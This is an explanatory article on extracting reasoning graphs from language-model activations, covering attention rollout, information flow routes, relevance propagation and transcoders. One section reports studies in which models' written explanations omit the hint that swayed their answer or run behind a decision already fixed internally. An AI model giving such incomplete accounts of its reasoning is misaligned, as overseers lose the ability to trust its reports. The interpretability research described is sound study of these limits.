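# Extracting an internal reasoning graph from a language model's activations

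## What an internal reasoning graph is, and the parts of a model it is drawn from

An internal reasoning graph is a diagram of how a language model computes an output. Its nodes represent intermediate results, and an arrow, or edge, runs from one node to another if the model used the first to compute the second. Researchers extract these graphs from the model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes while producing each word. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse engineer trained neural networks.

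Take the question: what is the capital of the state containing Dallas? The answer is Austin, and a person gets there by way of Texas, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, put the question to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by the company Anthropic, as an unfinished sentence: "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model completed it correctly. Most readers would expect a graph like this one:

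```
Dallas  --->  Texas  --->  Austin
                             ^
                             |
capital  --------------------+
```

Each part of the drawing is a claim about the model and needs its own evidence. The Texas node requires a pattern of activations that represents Texas during this prediction. The arrow from Dallas to Texas requires that processing the word "Dallas" produces this pattern, so that "Oakland" in the same place would produce a California pattern instead. The arrow from Texas to Austin is the hardest to justify. A model might represent Texas, along with many other things associated with Dallas, but answer from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. Texas would then be a real node with no arrow leading out of it. Leaving out a direct arrow from Dallas to Austin is also a claim, and apparently a false one here, since Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of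 a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

### The parts of a transformer

Claude 3.5 Haiku, like the other models discussed here, is a transformer. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, word fragments or special characters, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer.

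The account of this machinery that most interpretability work builds on comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At its centre is the residual stream, a running sum that the model keeps at every token position. If z(l) is the residual stream at one position after block l, and a(l) and m(l) are the outputs of that block's attention and MLP layers, then

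z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l).

Every layer reads from the running sum and adds its output back in. After the last block, the model converts the sum at the final position into a score (a logit) for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Because the final vector is the original token vector plus every layer's output, we can examine how much each output raised or lowered the score for "Austin". Information stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it. Block 20 may be the first to use a result from block 5, so the arrows in a reasoning graph often skip many layers.

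MLP layers work within a single token position. For example, an MLP layer could carry out the step from Dallas to the state it lies in at the position of "Dallas". But the model has to produce its answer at the last position, that of the word "is", and only attention can carry information between positions. Attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones.

An attention layer consists of several heads running in parallel, and the operation of each head splits into two parts. The query-key part settles where the head looks. It compares a vector computed at the current position (the query) with a vector computed at each position up to and including it (the keys), and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. The output-value part settles what the head copies: it multiplies the residual stream at each source position by a fixed matrix. With A(i,j) as the weight that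 position i gives to position j, x(j) as the residual stream at j, and W(V) and W(O) as the head's value and output matrices, the head adds to position i

Σⱼ A(i,j) · W(O) W(V) x(j).

Elhage and colleagues stress that the two parts of an attention head are completely separable. A graph can therefore show that information moved from "Dallas" to "is" without showing why the head attended to "Dallas".

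In a sense, the graph already exists in the network's wiring, which McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) treat as a causal graph in *The Hydra Effect*. They note that this puts researchers in an unusual position. In most sciences, the causal structure is unknown and experiments are expensive. Here, researchers know the whole structure, including every parameter, and can alter any variable and read all of them at once, but hardly any of the variables has an obvious meaning. Extraction mostly means turning this enormous graph into one that a person can read, with nodes that represent something meaningful.

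### Answering in one pass and reasoning in writing

A forward pass is one run through the model's layers, from input tokens to probabilities for the next token. To write more than one token, the system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Chain-of-thought means having a model write out intermediate steps before its answer, such as "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin". Once the token "Texas" is in the text, later passes can retrieve it through attention.

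A model's written reasoning steps may have little effect on its later computation, and its activations can hold intermediate results that it never writes down. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) describes written reasoning as hidden computation turned into tokens, which later passes may reuse or ignore. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, concludes that models do use their written steps as an external memory, but that several pathways and shortcuts run in parallel with the written sequence. It also reports that some stepwise internal processing appears to persist when experimenters replace the meaningful text with filler such as dots.

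### Three scales of graph

Researchers extract graphs at three scales, and the choice depends on the question they want to answer.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Question it answers | On the Dallas question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token graph | The vector at each token position and layer | Attention heads, MLP layers and the residual stream | Which tokens fed the answer, and by what route? | Where information left "Dallas" and where it reached "is" |
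| Feature graph | Features or neurons active during one prediction | Influence of one feature on another | What were the intermediate results? | Whether something that stands for Texas raised the score of "Austin" |
| Step graph | Sentences or other spans of written reasoning | Dependence of one step on an earlier one | Which written steps mattered to later ones? | Whether "Dallas is in Texas" affected the sentence that names Austin |

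The token graph follows the model's architecture most closely. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) starts from the vector that produces the prediction and traces back through the network, keeping only edges whose importance exceeds a threshold. Such a graph can show that the position of "Dallas" contributed to the answer through particular attention heads. It has no node for Texas, because each node is a token's whole vector, which holds many things at once.

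Getting a Texas node requires splitting the vectors into parts. Individual neurons are poor units because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a separate sparse network to find features, which are directions in activation space that are active on few inputs and often have a meaning one can name. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds graphs from such features. Each graph covers a single predicted token and, even after pruning, often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

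A long piece of written reasoning would need thousands of graphs of that kind. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) use the sentence as their unit because each new token depends on all the earlier ones, which makes the computation hard to decompose token by token. They find that a few sentences, typically ones that plan or backtrack, have a disproportionate influence on what follows. A sentence-level edge gives less detail, since it doesn't show what happened inside the forward passes that produced the sentence.

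### Graphs from text and graphs from activations

Researchers can draw a step graph without looking at the model's internals. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) uses a language model to list the facts and earlier steps that each step of a written solution directly uses, with a confidence between 0 and 1. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also gives each edge a type, such as inference, background knowledge or repetition. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) extract claims from a model's attempts at logic puzzles and check them against a program that implements the puzzle. They show two successful attempts by one model at the same puzzle, one with a tight graph and one with a sprawling graph, a difference that an accuracy score would not show.

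An edge in a graph of a model's written reasoning means that a reader, human or machine, judges one statement to rest on another, whereas an edge in a graph derived from activations is a claim that one quantity inside the model affected another. The two may agree, but the text alone cannot show that they do. Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, give the usual reasons: written explanations may be incomplete, constructed after the fact or strategically produced. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports direct evidence of a gap: on one set of exam questions, a model's final answer could be decoded from its activations well before the model committed to it in writing.

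Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, shows why reading more text would not help. The experiment adds a sentence to multiple-choice questions that says a domain expert chose a particular option, always a wrong one. Across three models this raised the rate of answering with that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Asked afterwards to explain the answer, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert in at most 1.8 percent of cases. One might conclude that the explanation was a story made up from the answer alone. But it is equally possible that the expert's opinion did shape the explanation and simply went unmentioned, and the transcript would look the same either way. (These were explanations after the fact; a chain-of-thought written on the way to an answer might do better.)

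### What counts as evidence for an edge

Attribution estimates how much one node contributed to another from quantities the model has already computed, without rerunning it on altered values. If a node is a sum of incoming vectors, one can calculate each vector's share. Attribution therefore takes little compute and can cover every edge of a large graph. However, the shares are valid only under the assumptions used to calculate them. Ferrando and Voita, for example, treat the attention weights as constants for a given prediction, so their edges describe what information moved given where each head attended. Attribution also includes everything that contributed, even heads that are active on nearly any text and unrelated to the task.

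Intervention means changing an activation during a run and measuring what changes downstream. The most common form is patching, in which the researcher inserts a value from another run. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features in their place, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence for the arrow from Texas to the answer than any share of a sum. But it covers only one change under the conditions tested, and doesn't show that the altered component is the only route or that it plays the same part on other prompts.

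A probe is a small model trained to predict some property from activations. If a probe can predict from the vector at "Dallas" that the state is Texas, then the vector contains that information, but later layers may never use it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that decodability is an association, so it doesn't support claims about what would happen if the activation changed. Probing is still a quick way to decide where to look, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends using it to generate hypotheses and then testing them with interventions. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that, for written reasoning in particular, a probe with a single target is a poor guide to the underlying computation.

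Combining decoding with intervention helps less than one might hope. In the expert-opinion experiment, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in one model's activations that recovered the suggested option almost perfectly (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Edits along that direction had a larger effect than edits along a random direction of matched geometry. But the same fitting procedure, run on scrambled labels, produced a direction with 61 to 76 percent of that effect, so most of the apparent influence of the expert's opinion did not depend on what the expert had said.

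### Direct and total effects

Even a clean intervention leaves it unclear which edge it has tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Dallas node D has the value 1, the Texas node T copies it (T = D), and the score for Austin is A = 3T + D = 4. If we set D to 0 and let everything downstream respond, T and the score both fall to 0. This drop of 4 is the total effect of Dallas on Austin. If we set D to 0 but hold T at 1, the score falls only to 3. This drop of 1 is the direct effect, and the other 3 of the total effect goes through Texas.

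In general, let Y be the outcome, Z the node that changes from z to z′, and M all the other nodes, with m their values in the original run. In the usual notation, do(·) means setting a variable from outside:

total effect = Y(do Z = z′) − Y(do Z = z)

direct effect = Y(do Z = z′, M = m) − Y(do Z = z)

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates the distinction between direct and indirect effects with a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill may directly raise the risk of thrombosis, but it also lowers the risk by preventing pregnancies, which can cause thrombosis too. Its total effect may therefore be less harmful than its direct effect, or even beneficial. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applies the same analysis to gender bias in language models. The mediator, which is pregnancy in Pearl's example, is now a neuron, an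 attention head or a whole layer.

In a linear system like the invented one, the direct effect per unit of change is the coefficient on the edge. In a nonlinear system, it depends on the values at which the other nodes are held. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if aspirin is held at zero, its untreated level, but it does at any other level. Transformers are nonlinear, so the strength of an edge may differ from one prompt to another.

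McGrath and colleagues use a very small model to show another way total effects can mislead. Let x take the value u, and let y = x + f, where f is a later component that depends on x. If f is 0 while x is intact but becomes u when someone sets x to 0, y never changes. The total effect of x is then zero, although x supplied all of y in the undisturbed run. The total effect is also zero if f always equals −x and cancels it. When they disabled attention layers in a language model with 7 billion parameters, a later attention layer often compensated for part of the loss, and some late MLP layers cancelled less than before. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. If suppressing Texas hardly changed the answer, Texas might not have mattered, or the shortcut from Dallas might have grown stronger in its absence.

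### The order of work

The researcher first chooses a scale, which determines what can be a node. The Dallas question calls for a feature graph because the node of interest is a concept that never appears in the text. The researcher then fixes the nodes, here the features active on the prompt, and computes the edges, usually by attribution because there can be millions of them. Pruning removes whatever contributes little to the output. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, it typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by a fifth. Someone then reads the texts on which each remaining feature is active, gives it a label such as "Texas", and groups features that play the same role. This step depends on human judgement, so Lindsey and colleagues settle their labels and groups before they look at any intervention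 results, which therefore cannot influence the labels. They then test the graph by intervening in the original model. It is worth measuring properties of the graph only after this test. These include its depth, the share of its nodes that lead to the answer, and its agreement with a reference graph. A reference graph is the dependency structure given by a proof or worked solution, for problems that have one.

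## Tracing which tokens fed an answer, layer by layer

The nodes of a token graph are the vectors at each token position and layer. Each position usually has two nodes per block, one for the vector after the attention layer and one for the vector after the MLP layer. Every attention head adds a separate edge for each position it can copy from. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) counts 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges for a 100-token input to a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer. Over 99 percent of those edges belong to attention, and most of the work is deciding which attention edges to keep.

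### Attention weights, rollout and flow

Attention weights are convenient edge strengths because the model already computes them and they sum to one at each position, but after the first layer they can be a poor guide to which input tokens affected the answer. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tested them on a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should agree with "key". They replaced each input token in turn with a placeholder and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then compared these importance scores with the attention weights at the position used to predict the answer. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer and never above 0.29 in the other five. After the first layer, the vector at each position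 already mixes information from other tokens. The vector at "cabinets" may mostly hold information about "key", so a head that attends to "cabinets" may be retrieving information about "key".

Abnar and Zuidema therefore trace the weights back to the input. They average the heads of each layer into one matrix W. Because the residual stream also carries each position's own vector forward, they mix in the identity matrix, giving A = 0.5W + 0.5I. Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the top layer down to the input. This is equivalent to multiplying the weights along each path between two nodes and summing the products over all paths. Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow between the two nodes, so the smallest weight on a path limits how much that path can carry.

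In an example with two tokens, "Dallas" and "is", and two layers, "is" gives "Dallas" a weight of 0.2 in layer 1 and 0.3 in layer 2, after the residual correction. Information from "Dallas" can reach the final vector at "is" through attention in layer 2 (0.3), or through attention in layer 1 and then along the residual stream (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14). Rollout adds these to get 0.44. Flow gives 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, because an edge with capacity 0.7 can carry the whole 0.2.

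In the top layer of the verb model, both methods correlated with the importance scores at about 0.7. On a model fine-tuned for sentiment, neither method's correlation with gradient-based importance scores exceeded 0.14. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that both methods are biased toward the earliest tokens in models that attend only backward, as today's language models do. Flow's running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, and *AtMan* (2023) rules it out for large language models because it takes too much compute. Rollout takes little compute, but *AtMan* notes that it ignores the output distribution, so on the Dallas prompt it would give the same scores for "Austin" and "Houston".

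Attention graphs are still in use. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) reweights one to count only flow that eventually reaches the answer, then uses the flow through each token to set that token's credit in reinforcement learning. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) interprets such numbers more cautiously, as describing propagation through attention rather than the exact evolution of the hidden states.

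A more basic problem with attention weights is that a weight only scales the vector the head copies, W(O)W(V)x(j), and that vector may be tiny. With invented numbers, a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found this pattern in BERT, an early transformer from Google. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads put very large weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage, and that changing those weights hardly affected the predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the lengths of the weighted vectors over 992 Wikipedia passages and found that the separator contributed little. Its weight and the length of its vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so they largely cancelled.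 Heads may attend to the separator when they have nothing to copy.

### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita avoid this problem by scoring the vectors that the model actually adds. Their algorithm works from the top down:

1. Start with one node, the vector at the last position after the last block.
2. Write this vector as the sum of everything that the model added to form it.
3. Score each term by its share of the sum.
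4. Keep the edges that score above a threshold (values between 0.01 and 0.04 in their experiments), along with the nodes these edges come from.
5. Repeat from step 2 for each new node, until none remain.

The score depends on how much shorter the sum becomes when one term is removed. They measure length with the L1 norm, the sum of a vector's absolute values. If y = z₁ + … + zₘ, then

fall(zⱼ) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖y − zⱼ‖₁, 0)

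score(zⱼ) = fall(zⱼ) / Σₖ fall(zₖ).

Suppose three vectors sum to (4, 0.5), which has an L1 norm of 4.5:

| Vector | Sum without it | L1 norm of that sum | Fall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 3 | 0.75 |
| (1, 1) | (3, −0.5) | 3.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| (0, −0.5) | (4, 1) | 5 | −0.5, floored at 0 | 0 |

The vector (0, −0.5) gets nothing because it works against the sum, which would be longer without it.

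An MLP layer gives only two terms, the layer's output and the residual stream. An attention layer gives one term for each head and source position, plus the residual stream. To separate the terms this way, Ferrando and Voita hold the attention weights constant and replace the normalisation step before the layer with a linear approximation. They then add up the scores of all heads that connect the same two nodes.

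Ferrando and Voita tested the method in GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". Other researchers had already used patching to find the attention heads responsible. The method's routes consisted mostly of these heads, but also included several that were active on almost every example. These generic heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for similar sentences with three different names. Extraction took 5 seconds for 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated method based on patching.

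In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the routes showed that almost no attention or MLP layer contributes anything at the first full stop in a text, except in the first and last few layers. When processing later tokens, the model treats that position as if it marked the beginning of the text. This happens even when the full stop belongs to an abbreviation, as in "St. Thomas". An edge from a full stop is therefore poor evidence that the punctuation mattered.

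*Harmonic Circuit* (Yu and Xia, 2026) tests the scores more rigorously, using two models that write music as text. The models had to predict the chord that resolves a progression in 963 passages from folk tunes. Yu and Xia scored the edges between positions by the same fall in the L1 norm, selected a connected set of strong edges (under 6 percent of the total) and set their attention weights to zero. This removed most of the models' ability to predict the right chord, while cutting the same number of random edges had almost no effect. Random edges are an easy control to beat, since most attention edges contribute very little. Still, the result shows that the high-scoring edges matter to the prediction, which attribution alone could not show.

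The scores still have two weaknesses. Each edge's score is relative to the node it enters, so an edge can score 30 percent even if that node barely passed the threshold. The score also doesn't measure the edge's effect on the answer, so a large addition to the final vector counts in full even if it doesn't affect whether "Austin" ranks above "Houston".

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the answer. It takes the logit of the predicted token, or the difference between two logits, as a stock of relevance and passes it backwards through the network by fixed rules. The rules are meant to conserve the total: at every layer, the relevance of all the nodes should still add up to the logit. (Constant terms in the model absorb some of it in practice.)

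For a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed. If output j is the sum z(j) = Σᵢ z(i)w(i,j), then

R(i) = Σⱼ [z(i)w(i,j) / z(j)] · R(j),

with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. If an output has relevance 10 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 3, they receive 4 and 6. At an activation function, which acts on one number at a time, relevance passes through unchanged.

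Attention and normalisation aren't linear, so they need rules of their own. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, make them linear by holding part of each constant. In an attention head they fix the attention weights. With y(i) = Σⱼ A(i,j)x(j) as the head's output at position i, leaving aside its value and output matrices, the rule becomes

R(x(j)) = Σᵢ [A(i,j)x(j) / Σₖ A(i,k)x(k)] · R(y(i)),

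applied to each component of the vectors separately. Relevance then flows only to what the head copied, and none goes to the queries and keys that set the weights. A normalisation layer subtracts the mean from a vector and divides by its standard deviation. Here they fix the divisor, which leaves a linear operation to which the ordinary rule applies.

Ali and colleagues needed the normalisation rule because a simpler method, multiplying each activation by the gradient of the logit with respect to it, loses almost all the relevance at each normalisation layer. The layer gives nearly the same output if its whole input doubles, so the gradient in that direction is close to zero. They prove that the share of relevance left after each normalisation layer is ε / (ε + variance), where ε is the small constant that the layer adds for stability. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, that is 0.001%.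 Once the attention weights and the normalisation divisor are treated as constants, however, gradient times activation gives exactly the LRP scores, so the whole computation takes one forward and one backward pass.

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that attention weights are constant. When a weight multiplies a value, each gets half of the relevance, and the weight's half continues through the softmax to the queries and keys. Tokens that influenced attention without being copied therefore receive credit, but relevance is no longer strictly conserved at the softmax.

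It isn't clear which version is better. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares them on about 29,000 sentences in which a model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. A method succeeds on a sentence if one of its two highest-ranked tokens belongs to the verb's subject. The comparison includes ALTI-Logit, an earlier method related to the flow-routes score. Unlike that score, ALTI-Logit takes the answer's logit into account.

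| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP, attention weights fixed | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Random scores would get 0.28 on GPT-2 and 0.24 on Llama. The ranking reverses between the two families, and Arras and colleagues can't explain why. The test also assumes that a model that picks the right verb used the subject to do so, which is likely but not certain.

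You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, object to the equal split because it makes relevance depend on the order of multiplication. If a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 by multiplying 2 by 3 first, the factors receive relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Setting any factor to zero reduces the output by 24 in either order. On BERT models that classify film reviews, You and colleagues found that holding the attention weights constant brought the scores closer to the effect of removing each token, particularly in the middle and late layers. In early layers the *AttnLRP* rule could do better. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier versions of LRP ignore positional encodings, which also breaks conservation.

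Recording how much relevance passes between each pair of nodes turns LRP into a graph. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) does this to study errors, tracing the difference between the logits of the wrong token and a contrasting one through the hidden states of every layer. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) builds a coarser graph, with one node for each token of the prompt and answer, and adds up influence along the paths back to the prompt. Researchers can also sum relevance over whole sentences or assign it to single neurons.

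### How small a graph can be

Pruning makes sense only if a small part of the graph largely determines the model's output. Kervadec and colleagues measured this with a method called s-Trace, on ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and up to 5,000 short passages from Wikipedia per model. They begin at the final vector, as Ferrando and Voita do, but limit the number of edges instead of setting a threshold. At each step they add the highest-scoring edge that leads into the graph so far. They then run the model with every other edge set to zero and compare its next-token probabilities with the original ones. They measure the difference by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

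The error falls in two phases. In the construction phase, between about 0.01 and 1 percent of all edges, each addition greatly improves the match. At around 0.1 percent, the subgraph already recovers the most likely next token, and by the end of the phase it accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the probability mass. In the refinement phase, the error shrinks slowly, and getting much closer to the full distribution takes about ten times as many edges. The 0.1 percent subgraph uses mostly early layers, and only half of its edges are attention edges. Refinement adds later layers and more attention heads.

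For the 100-token example, 0.1 percent is still about 5,000 edges, too many to read. Much of the core is also shared across inputs, since the sets of heads and layers involved in two random passages overlap by about half. This fits the generic heads in the flow routes, and suggests that a graph of one prediction mixes the computation of interest with computation that the model uses for nearly any text. The amount of computation does vary with the input, and in every model rare words needed larger subgraphs than frequent ones, with correlations between frequency and density of −0.22 to −0.45.

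Kervadec and colleagues score an edge by the L1 norm of its vector, as a share of the norms of all vectors entering the same node. In the worked example above, this gives 0.55, 0.36 and 0.09, so the vector that opposes the sum now gets some credit. They report that this simpler score reconstructs the output better than the flow-routes score. However, their version of the flow-routes score adds a constant to make all scores positive, whereas Ferrando and Voita set negative scores to zero. When thousands of small vectors enter a node, adding a constant could blur the differences between their scores, so the comparison is inconclusive. Setting edges to zero may also put the model in states it never reaches in normal use, and a better search might find smaller subgraphs.

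### Graphs summed over a dataset

In *GraphGhost*, Dai, Long and colleagues (2025) look for structure that recurs across many problems. They start from the last token of a written answer and find which tokens contributed to it and at which layers. They repeat this for every contributing token that the model wrote, until only tokens from the question remain. The tracing relies on transcoders, sparse networks trained to imitate the MLP layers, but the nodes of the resulting graph are only pairs of a token and a layer, such as the full stop at layer 22. They then merge the graphs of all the problems in a dataset, add up the weights of edges that recur, and rescale each node's weights to sum to one.

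They built such graphs for five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using datasets of mathematical, logical and scientific questions. Each problem took half an hour to three hours on one high-end processor. They then ranked the nodes with PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages, and set the top nodes to zero one at a time. On average, this changed the answer in 58 percent of cases for Qwen3-0.6B, 46 percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 28 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Zeroing the next ten nodes changed it in 38, 34 and 25 percent of cases, so the ranking is a poor guide to which nodes matter most in the Llama model.

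Removing the space token at layer 27 changed 97 percent of Qwen3's answers, more than removing any other node. Each node covers every occurrence of a token, so removing the space alters many positions at once, and some of the effect may only reflect how often spaces occur. Dai and colleagues also caution that tracing errors can add false edges or lose real ones.

### What a token graph leaves out

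In one case, Qwen3 wrongly counted 19 crayons. Setting the vector at the full stop to zero at layer 25 changed its answer to the correct 17. The vectors at full stops evidently affected the calculation, but the graph doesn't show what information they held. The Dallas prompt has the same problem. If "Oakland" replaced "Dallas", the same heads might copy from the same position at the same layers. The two token graphs could then be identical, even though one prediction went through Texas and the other through California. A high-scoring MLP edge at "Dallas" shows only that the layer changed the vector a lot.

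Ferrando and Voita recover some of the content by analysing the matrix W(O)W(V) of individual heads. They split it into its main output directions and list the vocabulary tokens that each direction promotes. Heads that are important for computer code promote tokens such as "return", "iOS" and "Xcode". These lists describe what a head can write on any text, but they don't identify what it copied from "Dallas" in one prediction.

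## Building a graph of the features active in one prediction

To find out what an attention head copied from "Dallas", researchers have to split the vector at that position into parts that each have a meaning. The neurons in an MLP layer are candidates for these parts. Each layer has several thousand neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by a number called its activation. If one neuron stood for Texas and another for capital cities, neurons could serve as the nodes of a feature graph.

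### Neurons with several meanings

However, most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory. In its simplest case, a network stores two features in a single number by adding the first feature's value and subtracting the second's. If the two are rarely active together, a positive number usually means the first is active and a negative number the second, so a simple nonlinear function can recover both almost perfectly. A linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. In such a network, a neuron responds to every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. Even when the features' directions are perpendicular to one another, a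 neuron can respond to several features if those directions don't line up with the neurons.

In either case, researchers have to look for directions other than those of the neurons. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network with one very wide hidden layer. It learns to reproduce the model's activation vectors while keeping only a few hidden units active for each one. Each hidden unit is a candidate feature.

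Neurons may be better units than this argument suggests. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 published transcoders, the sparse networks that imitate MLP layers, and found that many of their features copy single neurons, both in what activates them and in what they add to the residual stream. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these copies made up 58 percent of feature activations in the smallest model tested (1 billion parameters) and 83 percent in the largest (27 billion). A neuron's strongest activations were also about as consistent in meaning as a transcoder feature's, and its unrelated meanings appeared mostly among its weaker activations. Learned features did much better on narrow concepts. For a given two-word phrase, the best transcoder feature was active on the phrase in 76 percent of cases, while the best neuron almost never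 was. Learned features therefore seem most useful for specific concepts and in early layers, where few of them match a neuron.

### Why a transcoder suits tracing better than an autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder splits a vector into features, but a graph also needs the connections between features on either side of an MLP layer. A feature is usually a mixture of very many neurons, so an earlier feature influences a later one through all those neurons and their nonlinearities. Researchers can estimate this influence for one prompt by multiplying the earlier feature's activation by a gradient. But the gradient changes with the prompt, so the estimate doesn't describe the layer in general.

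Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replace the layer instead. Their transcoder reads the same vector h as the MLP layer and learns to produce the same output from a small number of active features:

a = ReLU(W(enc) h + b(enc))

output = W(dec) a + b(dec)

loss = ‖MLP(h) − output‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The first term of the loss penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises activity, with λ setting the balance between them. Each feature i has an encoder vector e(i), which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector d(i), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. If feature j belongs to a later layer at the same token position, feature i contributes to it, along the residual stream,

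a(i) · (d(i) · e(j)).

Only the activation a(i) depends on the prompt. The dot product is fixed once training ends.

Suppose a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one prompt. With autoencoders, an experiment on that prompt doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature. With transcoders, researchers can compare the fixed dot products for every earlier feature. The same calculation works for tokens. For one feature in GPT-2 Small, the tokens with the largest direct effect included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so researchers could identify it as a surname feature without reading any example texts.

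Dunefsky and colleagues also checked whether transcoder features are harder to interpret than autoencoder features. They shuffled 50 random features from a transcoder with 50 from an autoencoder and judged each without knowing which it came from. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features, a difference too small to be meaningful with samples of this size.

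### The cross-layer transcoder

The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues rest on a variant called the cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. With h(l) as the vector read at layer l and m(l) as the original MLP output there, the feature activations and the reconstructed output are

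a(l) = JumpReLU(W(enc, l) h(l))

m̂(l) = Σₖ W(dec, k→l) a(k), for all layers k up to and including l.

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

reconstruction loss = Σₗ ‖m̂(l) − m(l)‖²

sparsity loss = λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖D(i, l)‖ · a(i, l))

D(i, l) is all the decoder vectors of feature i at layer l joined end to end, and c is a constant. Without the factor ‖D‖, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features.

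Some features stop activating during training. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a third penalty, which pushes the inputs of inactive features back up towards the threshold. Shabalin, Piotrowski, Tigges and colleagues, in their part of a review of replications by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, warn that such a penalty can give a false impression of improvement, because it may keep features active that contribute little to the computation.

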